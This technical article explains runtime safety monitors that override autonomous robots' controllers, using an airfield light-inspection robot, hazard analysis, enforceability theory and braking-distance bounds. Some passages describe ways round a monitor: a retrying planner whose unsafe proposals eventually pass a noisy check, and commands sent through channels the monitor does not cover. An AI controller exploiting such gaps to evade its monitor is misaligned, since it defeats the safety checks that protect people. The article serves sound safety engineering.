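# Runtime enforcement of safety invariants on autonomous robots: warning states, interventions and forced stops

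## How a safety monitor overrides a robot's controller

Runtime enforcement keeps an autonomous robot within a safety rule while it is running. The robot is normally steered through its task by the nominal controller, a large, untrusted piece of software that nobody has shown to be safe. It can be a planner, a learned policy or a mixture of the two. A small, trusted component called the safety monitor can overrule it. The monitor reads a few measured quantities, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle, and restricts what the robot does next when one of them comes too close to a limit. The literature has many names for this component, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers.

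The monitor enforces a safety invariant, a condition on observable quantities that must hold at all times. Any action it can take to protect the invariant is an intervention. The bluntest common intervention is the forced stop, which halts the robot whatever the nominal controller commands.

### A robot on a runway at night

The French company Sterela built a prototype robot, the 4MOB, to measure the brightness of runway lights. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends measuring it every month, and an airfield whose lights fall short may not take traffic. Human operators do this work, typically between one and four in the morning, and repeated exposure to intense lamps in the dark can strain their eyes. Most of what follows about the robot comes from *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Lola Masson's doctoral thesis at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory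 in Toulouse.

The robot is a four-wheel-drive platform with a light sensor on a support that sticks out to one side. The sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. To start a mission, the operator loads a map and names the runway to check. The robot drives to the runway, follows the lights down one side and back up the other, then returns to base. The operator supervises with a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot in the dark at that distance. The robot must never cross certain parts of the airfield.

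The hazard analysis of this mission includes the operator loading the wrong map at the first step. The robot then computes its route from that map and may drive through a prohibited zone. This can happen even if the planning algorithm has no bugs, because it can find a good route across the wrong airfield.

### The control loop and the monitor beside it

Without a monitor, the robot repeats a single loop. Sensors measure its position, speed and surroundings, and the nominal controller turns those measurements into commands that move the robot. Masson describes the classic arrangement of this software as three layers. A decisional layer computes plans from an abstract picture of the world, with no guarantee of finishing on time. An executive layer converts each plan into a sequence of tasks. A functional layer reads the sensors, computes trajectories and commands the actuators (the motors,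 steering and brakes), so a mistake in any layer can affect how the robot moves.

The safety monitor runs a second and much shorter loop:

1. It takes its own observations of the robot and the surroundings.
2. It computes the quantity that appears in the invariant. For the prohibited zone this is one number, the distance from the robot to the zone.
3. It compares that number with a threshold set some way short of the limit, because a moving platform needs time and room to stop.
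4. While the distance stays above the threshold, the monitor does nothing, and the nominal controller's commands reach the wheels unchanged.
5. When the distance falls below the threshold, the robot is in a warning state, one step away from breaking the rule, and the monitor intervenes. On the 4MOB it stops the platform, whatever the planner wants at that moment.

The monitor's logic amounts to a list of if-then rules. In Masson's example, if the platform goes too fast, the monitor applies the brakes.

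Designs differ in where the monitor intervenes in the control loop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, places the monitor between the controller and the machine, so every command passes through it. Masson's monitor sits outside the control channel and acts mostly through actuators such as the brakes, though it can also filter commands. In either design, the nominal controller must not be able to bypass the monitor. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) state this as a no-bypass assumption, under which the robot executes either an action the monitor has admitted or a separately certified fallback, and the controller has no other channel to the actuators.

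On a robot built from off-the-shelf software, commands have to be deliberately rerouted through the monitor so that they can't bypass it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a tool that does this for ROS 2, a widely used software platform on which robot programs exchange messages. The tool generates a monitor and reroutes selected traffic through it. It was tested on a simulated mobile robot with an arm, where one software package controlled driving and another controlled the arm. The safety rule allowed the robot to drive only with the arm in a safe configuration, and prohibited starting any new arm movement or gripper opening while it drove. The monitor rejected requests that conflicted with this rule and passed on the rest, and neither package had to be modified. However, a program that reached the motors through a channel that hadn't been rerouted would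 escape the check.

### Why the monitor is separate and simple

A monitor that shares sensors or software with the controller can also share its errors. Masson describes a museum-style tour-guide robot that operated for five months with, among other protections, an independent monitor on its own hardware. That monitor had limited sensing and few ways to intervene, but no fault in the main software could affect it. A 2012 design by Woodman and colleagues could do more, filtering commands as well as stopping the robot, but it relied on the controller's view of the world and so could make the same mistakes. In July 2016, a Knightscope security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground. The robot had not detected the child, so a monitor using the same detector would not have braked for the child.

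Separating the monitor from the controller also keeps the safety argument valid when the controller changes. Developers retrain and replace learned policies far more often than anyone can recertify a whole robot. Wan and colleagues aim for a safety argument that rests on the monitor alone, so that the policy can change without anyone repeating the argument. They also show how easily a design can fail to achieve this. A monitor might work from noisy measurements, test each proposed action separately, and wrongly admit an unsafe one 5% of the time. If a planner keeps submitting unsafe proposals until one passes, and the errors are independent, the probability that one gets through within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The planner need not be hostile, because such software normally retries after a rejection. Their remedy is to have the monitor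 certify a whole set of actions without relying on the controller's proposals, and to bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.

One reason to keep a safety monitor simple is that engineers cannot fully verify the nominal controller. Model checking searches every state of a mathematical model for violations, but the state space can be too large to explore, and a model small enough to search may no longer resemble the robot. Testing covers only the situations somebody thought to stage. Even a system proven correct under its design assumptions may fail when the environment departs from them, as Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. Neural networks are also hard to verify because they learn from examples and have no precise specification to check them against. Ferreira and colleagues add that a network can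 give a wrong answer with high confidence. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, new control methods have historically appeared years to decades before the techniques for verifying them.

Verification is still feasible for small pieces of software. Täubig and colleagues, whose 2012 work Masson cites, used a theorem prover to show that an algorithm for avoiding stationary obstacles was correct, and obtained a safety certification for it. A monitor should be about that small, because it is the last barrier when every other protection on the robot has failed, and engineers can hold it to a higher standard of assurance when there is little code to examine.

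The pairing of a complex controller with a simple, verifiable one goes back to Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control to the simple controller as the system nears an unsafe region. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, applies this approach to self-driving cars. It builds on an earlier design in which machine learning drives the car while a safety layer runs a classical, geometric obstacle detector on laser-scanner data. Unlike the neural network, this detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. More distant obstacles must be taller for the guarantee to hold. The bound gives a top speed at which the car can always stop in time.

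The geometric detector detects only that something is there, and in the earlier design the safety layer could respond only with a full stop. This made it conservative even when the machine-learning layer had no fault. Safety certification standards keep unverifiable machine-learning outputs out of the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue for relaxing this rule under stated conditions, for instance to let the safety layer use the learned lane detector. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar problem in perception. A plain laser reading cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom a car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly may be enough, and a car that stops for everything is hardly usable. These are good reasons to use more than the simplest monitor, but each learned input brings back some of the uncertainty the monitor was meant to remove.

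A monitor that never lets the robot move would be safe but useless, so designers also ask for permissiveness, meaning that the robot can still reach the states its task requires. In an example from LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a mobile robot must always be able to reach a speed above zero.

### Runtime verification, emergency stops and obstacle avoidance

Runtime verification uses much of the same machinery as enforcement. A verification monitor checks a running system's current execution against a formal property and delivers a verdict. Because it examines only that execution, it avoids the state explosion that makes model checking infeasible. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this as accepting weaker guarantees in exchange for scalability. The verdict may raise an alarm or prompt a person to step in,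 whereas enforcement must change the system's behavior before a violation occurs.

Sarwar and colleagues give the example of a car on adaptive cruise control, travelling at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another that holds a steady 50 kilometres per hour. The gap must stay above 10 metres, but a faulty controller accelerates several times and then fails to slow down, which would eventually bring the gap below the limit. A verifier would report the breach, while the enforcer prevents it by editing the stream of commands. It delays the first acceleration from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, because the gap is still too small for it, and inserts a command to hold speed at 5.22 seconds. It suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserts a deceleration at about 10.67 seconds, when the controller has sent no command. Blocking bad commands would not have been enough, because the controller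 also failed to send a command that was needed. With these edits, the gap stays above 10 metres.

Blocking a message does not necessarily stop a robot. In ROS 2, a long task such as driving to a point runs as an "action", in which a client program sends a goal to a server, and the server accepts it, works on it and sends back progress reports. Paltrinieri and Ferrando explain that if a monitor detects a violation in a progress report and suppresses the report, the client gets no sign of the problem and the robot keeps driving. Their monitor therefore rejects a bad goal before it reaches the server, or sends a cancellation for a goal already under way. But a cancellation is only a request to the navigation software, and a server that had hung might not act on it. A forced stop that has to work when the nominal controller fails must act closer to the motors.

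The red emergency stop button can override a robot's controller, but a person has to press it. ISO's standard for this function, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function "initiated by a single human action". It must be available at all times and override every other function, and it stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The standard classes it as a complementary measure and doesn't allow it to substitute for safeguards. The EU's Machinery Regulation also treats emergency stop devices as a backup to other safeguards, and it requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor can order actions.

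A stop button is not enough, as the airport robot shows. Its operator stands at the end of a dark runway and knows only what the tablet displays. To stop the robot short of a prohibited zone, the operator would have to notice on the screen that it is off course and then react, while at full speed the robot travels another 1.4 metres every second. If the operator loaded the wrong map, the display may look entirely normal.

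Most mobile robots have some form of obstacle avoidance in the planner, which needs no human attention. But it is part of the nominal controller and fails along with it. A planner that steers around every prohibited zone on its map gives no protection if the map is wrong or the planner has crashed. Moving the check into a separate monitor would not protect against a wrong map if the monitor took the zones' positions from the same operator-loaded map. Masson's hazard analysis therefore recommends both marking the prohibited zones so that the robot can detect them even with an erroneous map, and monitoring the robot's distance to them.

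## Which safety rules can be enforced at run time

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can measure how close the robot is to breaking the rule and act in time to prevent it. Engineers usually start with a list of ways the robot could do harm, and a monitor can prevent only some of them.

### From a hazard to an invariant

Masson used HAZOP-UML, a method from LAAS-CNRS, to find the hazards of the 4MOB. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. Analysts combine each parameter of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify possible deviations. For example, "more" temperature means the temperature is too high, and "reverse" flow means a product is flowing backwards. For each deviation, they look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

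A robot has no obvious list of parameters, so Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard graphical notation for software design. The diagrams show the messages that pass between people and the robot during a mission, and the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task. Guiochet's running example is a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up. One condition for this task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to that condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, which could end in a fall. This task alone has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations.

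The diagrams for the 4MOB contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts gave a concrete interpretation to 226 of these and a severity above zero to 97. The wrong map came from applying "other than" to the message "load map". The same guide word applied to "move to runway 1" gives a robot that drives to another runway, possibly one open for landing. "No" applied to "follow the line" gives a robot that wanders into the lamps. The analysis ended with ten hazards:

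| Hazard | What deals with it |
|---|---|
| Runway open to planes | Operating rule |
| Battery charge not sufficient | Operating rule |
| Lights not correctly verified | Operating rule |
| Operator unavailable | Operating rule |
| Debris left on the runway | Mechanical structure |
| Dangerous velocity | Monitor |
| Robot falls during loading or unloading | Operating rule |
| Impossible to free the runway | Monitor |
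| Movement in an unauthorized zone | Monitor |
| Collision with an obstacle | Monitor |

Only four of the ten were assigned to the monitor. Five became operating rules for people, such as having the control tower validate each mission so that nothing else uses the runway. Debris was left to the robot's mechanical design. A monitor would be little help with these six, because no command to the wheels can keep an operator available or a loose part attached.

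Guiochet acknowledges that HAZOP-UML, like any single technique, does not find every hazard. It covers hazards that arise in operation, so sharp edges and electric shocks need separate treatment. Its results also depend on the analysts' judgement. A monitor that enforced its four rules perfectly would still not protect against a hazard the analysts had missed.

### Rewriting a rule the monitor cannot enforce

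Some hazards translate almost directly into invariants. "Dangerous velocity" becomes *v* < *v*max, where *v* is the measured speed and *v*max the highest speed allowed. "Impossible to free the runway" is harder to translate. The robot must be off the runway quickly if an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and the original plan was for it to drive itself away. Engineers would then have had to certify everything the drive depends on, including navigation, sensors, actuators and battery. The robot can't measure its battery charge precisely, so it might run out of power before it got clear.

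Masson's solution was to have the operator fetch the robot. This works if the operator has time to reach it and knows where it is. In the dark, the operator knows only the position the robot transmits. Masson assumes this position is correct, so the operator can lose track of the robot only if it moves while communication is down. The rule therefore became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational". The monitor can observe how long communication has been down and whether the robot is moving, and a forced stop is enough to enforce the rule.

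The new rule is enforceable, but it covers less than the old one. It ensures that the robot can be found, but an operator must now be there to clear the runway. The possibility that no operator is available is one of the hazards left to operating rules.

The collision rule also needed careful wording. If the rule were that the robot must never touch an obstacle, a pedestrian could break it by walking into a parked robot, and no intervention would prevent it. Masson's formal version counts a collision as catastrophic only when the robot is moving, and assumes that the robot isn't responsible for being hit from behind. According to Masson, no method exists for this kind of reformulation. It has to be done by hand, and some causes of a hazard may be impossible to translate into invariants.

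### Safety properties and liveness properties

The general theory of enforceable rules comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about other possible runs or future steps, so it has to reject a run based on the steps so far. Once it terminates the program, no later step can make the run acceptable.

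Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Formally, a property *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates it,

∃*i* ∀τ : σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run and τ is any continuation. In words, every violation happens at a specific step, and no continuation can repair it.

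A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot returns to base. The robot could still return no matter how long it has been away, so the monitor can never detect a definite violation. Halting the robot would prevent it from returning.

Schneider enforces a safety property with a security automaton, a state machine that a monitor runs alongside the program. In one example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits every step. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no transition for sending, so if the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it. The rule that a robot may drive only with its arm in a safe configuration has the same structure, with one state that permits driving and another that doesn't.

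Security automata are easy to combine, because several running together enforce all their rules at once. Combining rules is harder when a robot's monitor can do more than halt, since two interventions may conflict. Masson's method therefore ends with a check that the strategies for different invariants are consistent. Schneider also points out that a monitor can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, but this forbids some harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all runs.

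### Edit automata, soundness and transparency

Terminating the program is a blunt response. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses a more capable monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions that the program did not attempt.

A monitor must be sound and transparent. It is sound if its output always obeys the rule. If a program already obeys the rule, a transparent monitor leaves its behavior unchanged, or at least equivalent. A monitor that blocks everything can be sound, but it isn't transparent.

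Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The monitor holds back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they have succeeded. If the series turns out to be legal, the monitor releases it; otherwise, nothing reaches the outside world. Database transactions work similarly. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit, because the monitor releases nothing until the audit takes place.

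The method fails for actions that need a response from the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out, for example, that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. The method also fails for actions whose effect depends on when they happen.

### What changes when the program drives a robot

Both of these exceptions apply to almost everything a robot does. A monitor can't hold back ten seconds of driving to see whether it ends well, and a braking command released two seconds late has a different effect. Sarwar and colleagues therefore define an enforcer for physical systems so that it must respond to each command immediately and can't take back earlier output. It can still suppress, delay or insert individual commands, as in their cruise-control example, but it can't wait for the whole sequence before deciding.

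Schneider saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems, but identified an exception that is important for robots. A rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce the rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the halt.

In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this exception into a general condition in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They separate actions that the monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A rule is enforceable by halting only if every violation comes from an action the monitor could have blocked. The monitor can enforce "No login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login. It cannot enforce "Every request gets a delivery within three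 time units", because the violation comes from a tick of the clock, which it cannot block. For rules that a finite state machine can express, an algorithm can decide whether the rule is enforceable and construct the monitor.

On a robot, the monitor can block motor commands but can only observe a pedestrian's next step or a gust of wind. This is why Masson's wording of the collision rule matters. If contact counts only while the robot is moving, a stationary robot can't violate the rule, whatever a pedestrian does.

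Many useful robot rules fail the test. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, describe a flight rule for a NASA experimental aircraft, which must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. They write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□((cmd = takeoff) → ♢[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

The square means "always" and the diamond with its bounds means "at some point in the next 40 seconds". Without a time limit, "eventually reach 600 feet" would be a liveness property. The limit makes it a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation, but cutting the motors can't make the aircraft climb. A geofence, which keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area, is better suited to enforcement because the aircraft's movement is what takes it across the boundary.

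Even a rule about the robot's own movement can become impossible to enforce if the monitor intervenes too late. Suppose a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. With the speeds and braking limit from Sarwar and colleagues' case study, a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour behind one at 50, and braking at 6 metres per second squared, closes the gap by another 31 metres before the speeds match. At a gap of 15 metres the car still satisfies the rule, but no available command will prevent a violation. Sarwar and colleagues call a rule non-enforceable if the enforcer can reach a point where it needs a corrective action and none is available. The enforcer can avoid this by adding a margin and intervening earlier, which in effect enforces a stricter rule.

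The stricter rule makes the monitor less transparent. In the cruise-control example, the safety rule requires a gap of only 10 metres, but the enforcer permits acceleration only when the gap is at least 100. It delayed the first acceleration at a gap of about 99 metres, when the car was still slower than the one ahead and could have accelerated briefly without danger. The enforcer is transparent with respect to the stricter rule, but it altered behavior that the 10-metre rule would have allowed. Any monitor that needs a margin will sometimes alter safe behavior, so Masson's requirement of permissiveness, which allows some needless interruptions, suits a robot better than transparency.

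The last difference is that a robot, unlike a terminated program, can still cause harm after the monitor orders it to halt. It takes time to stop, and it remains a physical obstacle afterwards. If the 4MOB loses communication on a runway, the monitor makes it stop there, where a landing aircraft could hit it.

### Violated invariants in robot software

Many robot projects have never written down the invariants a monitor would need. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of five proprietary and four open-source robot systems by a team at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. The team replayed recorded messages with altered values and checked for broken safety rules as well as crashes. Only one proprietary system, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification.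 In that system, 22 of 27 bugs were invariant violations that testing only for crashes would have missed.

Nine of the 34 bugs in the open-source systems were invariant violations. The TurtleBot rover and the ArduPilot drone software broke their documented speed limits, the arm of the Fetch warehouse robot bent several joints too far, and the Niryo One arm hit its own body. The testers also found a self-collision in one of the proprietary robots, which was designed to assist people. They reported it, but the developers didn't fix it, and the robot later damaged its end effector (the tool at the end of the arm) beyond repair. These results are five years old and come mostly from deliberately corrupted inputs, so they don't show how often robots break such rules in normal use.

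They do show how easily the simple checks that make up a monitor can go wrong. Negative speeds and the value "not a number" caused speed violations in several systems. A check that only compares the speed with an upper limit will accept −5 metres per second. ArduPilot broke its speed limit even in normal operation, because each component of the velocity was within the limit while the overall speed was not. If the limit is 1 metre per second, for instance, a robot moving at 0.9 in each of two perpendicular directions exceeds it, because its overall speed is about 1.27.

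### Safety rules written in ordinary language

Newer robots that take instructions in ordinary language need safety rules for tasks their designers didn't list in advance. Many such rules exist in manuals and operating procedures, but a monitor can't enforce them as written prose. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to convert laboratory safety rules into runtime checks. For example, a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite becomes a check that runs whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix. The check blocks the action if the destination container already holds an incompatible substance.

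The researchers started with 203 rules and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. On rules from sources the model had not seen in training, the full system recovered the exact condition to check in only 23.1% of cases. In simulated laboratory tasks, its rate of unsafe events was 23.8%, compared with 39.5% for the same model before training and 34.2% for simple pattern matching. This is a real improvement, but the system is still far from sound, because a monitor can correctly enforce a condition that the model has mistranslated. The checks also require data on what each container holds. A simulator already has this data, but a real laboratory would have to measure the contents or keep reliable records.

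Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, give the language model a smaller role. Their system, SafeGate, has the model look for hazards in each command using a fixed grid, much as HAZOP analysts use guide words. It then matches the hazards to safety conditions that people have written in advance. SafeGate uses fixed rules to decide whether to authorize the command, reject it or ask for more information. If a hazard matches none of the conditions, the system doesn't proceed until someone has written a new one.

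On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorized 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Two earlier constraint-based systems authorized 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. This benchmark tested only the decision made before the robot starts moving. For the runtime monitor, Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from trials on a real robot.

Much like a security automaton, that monitor halts the robot and rejects all further actions after any violation. It checks some conditions before each action but checks the invariants only afterwards. SafeGate also tests the whole plan against the invariants in advance, which can catch violations predictable from the plan. But if something unexpected happens during an action, the monitor may halt the robot only after an invariant has failed.

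## Safe, warning and catastrophic states

To prevent harm, a monitor must detect the states from which the robot's next step could violate an invariant, because halting the robot after the violation is too late. Masson therefore classifies states as safe, warning or catastrophic, separately for each invariant.

### Definitions of the three classes

A state here is one combination of the values that the monitor observes, such as a speed and a distance. Anything the monitor doesn't measure is not part of the state. The invariant divides the states in two: those that violate it are catastrophic, and the rest are non-catastrophic. How the non-catastrophic states divide further depends on where the robot can go next. If *s* → *c* means that the robot can pass from state *s* to state *c* in one step, the definitions are:

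- A catastrophic state violates the invariant.
- A warning state *s* satisfies the invariant, but *s* → *c* for some catastrophic state *c*.
- A safe state satisfies the invariant, and no single step from it leads to a catastrophic state.

Every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one passes through a warning state. The state just before the first catastrophic state on the path satisfies the invariant but is one step from violating it, so it is a warning state. A monitor therefore does not need to intervene in safe states. If it blocks every step from a warning state to a catastrophic one, a robot that starts in a safe state can never reach a catastrophic state.

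States are classified by the steps the robot could take without a monitor. Masson's models include every step by default, and engineers delete only the physically impossible ones, so the classes don't depend on the nominal controller behaving well. Most often, engineers delete steps that violate continuity, the rule that a quantity can move only to a neighbouring range of values in one step. For the speed limit *v* < *v*max, Masson uses three ranges: below *v*max minus a margin, inside the margin, and at or above *v*max. Speed cannot jump from the lowest range to the highest, so the lowest range is safe and only the middle one is a warning state.

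A step in this model has no fixed duration, and a robot can stay inside the margin for many of the monitor's readings. But continuity holds on a real robot only if the robot can't cross the margin between two readings. At 1.4 metres per second, with a reading every 0.3 seconds, the 4MOB travels 42 centimetres between readings. If the margin around a prohibited zone were 30 centimetres wide, the robot could be outside the margin at one reading and inside the zone at the next.

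With two quantities, warning states can look harmless. Masson describes a factory robot from the German company KUKA that carries an arm on a mobile platform. The arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set speed. Three speed ranges and two arm positions give six states, of which one is catastrophic. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, a presentation of the LAAS-CNRS method, count three warning states:

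| Platform speed | Arm | Step that leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the margin | Extended | The platform speeds up |
| Above the limit | Folded | The arm extends |
| Inside the margin | Folded | Both happen at once |

Driving fast with a folded arm is a warning state only because the arm could extend next. The driving itself breaks no rule, and the robot may be far from any person or wall.

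### Why a violation counts as irreversible

In Masson's models, a catastrophic state is a sink, meaning no step leads out of it. For example, backing away after a collision does not undo the injury. The assumption also simplifies the monitor's task, because engineers only have to show that the robot cannot reach a catastrophic state and don't have to specify how the monitor should recover from one. Likewise, nothing that happens later can repair a violation of one of Schneider's safety properties.

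Treating a violation as irreversible is harder to justify for a speed limit. A robot that exceeds its limit by 0.05 metres per second for a tenth of a second has usually harmed nobody, but the model puts that moment in the same class as a crash. This is a practical problem because speed controllers overshoot. Suppose a robot normally drives at 1.4 metres per second and briefly reaches 1.5 whenever the ground slopes down. A monitor that shuts the robot down at a fixed limit needs that limit to be above 1.5, or it will keep stopping healthy robots. It would then miss a fault that held the robot at 1.5 all day.

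Kane and Koopman (2013), in *Ride-through for Autonomous Vehicles*, examined tolerating small, transient violations. They found that this allowed a tighter speed limit than a fixed threshold did, without causing false-alarm shutdowns. Because some overshoot is a normal part of control, they also added state machines that choose the bound according to what the vehicle is doing. On an autonomous utility vehicle, these changes improved speeding detection and shortened the stopping distance after a shutdown, without requiring a higher false-alarm rate. According to Masson, their design first attempts a soft stop, then a hard stop if the vehicle has not reached a safe state. The soft stop runs inside the controller, so it is unavailable when the controller has failed.

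Tolerating a violation makes sense when the limit is set below the level that causes harm, as a speed limit usually is, but not for contact with a person, where the harm occurs in the first instant. Engineers who want the tolerance can also keep the strict three-class model and build the tolerance into the invariant, for example by counting speeding as catastrophic only if it lasts longer than half a second. The monitor then has to measure a duration, as Masson's already does when communication is down.

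### Reaction distance and braking distance

The margin must be wide enough that an intervention starting at its outer edge takes effect before the robot reaches the limit. Masson sets the width by worst-case analysis of how the robot moves and how long the monitor takes to detect the crossing and respond. For a fixed prohibited zone and a forced stop, the margin is the distance the robot travels before it starts braking plus its braking distance.

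The robot first covers a reaction distance, because it keeps moving while the monitor takes a reading, decides and applies the brakes. At speed *v* and with a reaction time *t*, this distance is *vt*. The robot then covers a braking distance. If it slows at a constant rate *b*, it needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*b*. Together:

margin = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

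The 4MOB's top speed is 1.4 metres per second. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react at that speed and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels 0.42 metres before braking and 0.98 metres while braking, for a margin of 1.40 metres.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At half the top speed the same robot needs only 0.46 metres in total, so a fixed threshold of 1.40 metres stops a slow robot much earlier than necessary. A threshold that changes with speed would avoid this, but the monitor would need a reliable speed measurement.

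A fixed threshold also depends on the robot obeying its speed limit. At 2 metres per second, the robot would need 2.60 metres to stop, so a monitor that braked at 1.40 metres would let it into the zone. If the speed rule allows the robot to briefly reach 1.5 metres per second, the zone margin must increase to 1.58 metres.

### A proved bound for stationary obstacles

The simple sum assumes that the robot holds its speed during the reaction time, but a faulty controller might accelerate instead. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a bound that allows for this. In their model the controller chooses a command, the robot moves for at most *ε* seconds, and then the controller chooses again. Braking is always an option, and a stopped robot can stay where it is. The robot can accelerate or choose a new curve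 only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

*v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

where *A* is its maximum acceleration. Below that distance, a moving robot has to brake.

The formula describes a robot that accelerates as hard as it can for one full cycle and then brakes. With *A* = 0.5 metres per second squared and the earlier numbers, the 4MOB covers 0.44 metres during the cycle and reaches 1.55 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 1.20 metres, so the bound is about 1.64 metres. With *A* set to zero, the bound is 1.40 metres, as before, so allowing for acceleration during one cycle adds 24 centimetres to the margin.

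Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot that starts at rest and follows this rule never touches a stationary obstacle. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof shows that the distance to the obstacle stays above *v*²/2*b*, the robot's current braking distance, through every cycle. It treats speed, acceleration, braking and cycle time as symbols, so the result holds for any values of them. The result also holds for any controller that respects the condition.

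The bound is conservative in some respects. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measured distance separately along two axes and required only the larger of the two to exceed the bound. The protected area is therefore a square, and an obstacle on the diagonal may have to be up to 2.32 metres away in a straight line. They also assumed at first that the robot always accelerates at its maximum. A refined version of the check uses the acceleration that the controller has requested. Under this version, the 4MOB could hold its speed for another cycle at 1.5 metres from an obstacle but could not accelerate fully. A monitor can use the refined version only if it receives each command before the motors do, and a monitor outside the control channel may not.

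### Errors in position, speed and braking

So far the monitor knows exactly where the robot is. If the measured position can be wrong by up to Δ*p*, Mitsch and colleagues add Δ*p* to the distance. For an error in the speed reading, they use the highest speed consistent with the reading. For weak brakes, they replace *b* with the lowest deceleration the robot can count on, and still assume full acceleration, because the robot might speed up on good ground and then have to brake on a slippery patch. They proved these extensions for the moving-obstacle version of the rule, which also covers obstacles that stand still. Applied to the 4MOB with assumed errors, they give:

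| Assumption | Distance at which the robot must brake |
|---|---|
| Exact measurements, full brakes | 1.64 m |
| Speed reading up to 0.1 m/s too low | 1.83 m |
| Position wrong by up to 0.5 m | 2.14 m |
| Brakes at half strength | 2.85 m |
| All three at once | 3.70 m |

The worst-case distance is more than twice the distance for exact measurements. Better brakes or better positioning would therefore give the robot more usable space around a prohibited zone without changing the rule.

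Some quantities have no obvious worst case, such as soil strength, which changes from one patch of ground to the next. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2026) describes a monitor that uses field tests to model how far a vehicle sinks under pressure. The monitor puts an upper confidence bound on the cost of crossing the ground and checks each planned motion against a maximum sinkage and a rollover margin. If the risk of violating either limit is too high, it switches to a certified fallback that can slow the vehicle or keep it farther from soft ground. A confidence bound is weaker than a worst-case limit because the ground may still be softer than the bound allows for.

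### Passive safety and passive friendly safety

No robot can guarantee that a moving obstacle will never hit it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement called passive safety: the robot must be at rest if contact occurs. Masson's collision rule, which counts contact only while the robot is moving, has the same form. To satisfy it, the monitor needs an upper limit *V* on the speed of obstacles, and the required distance becomes

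*v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

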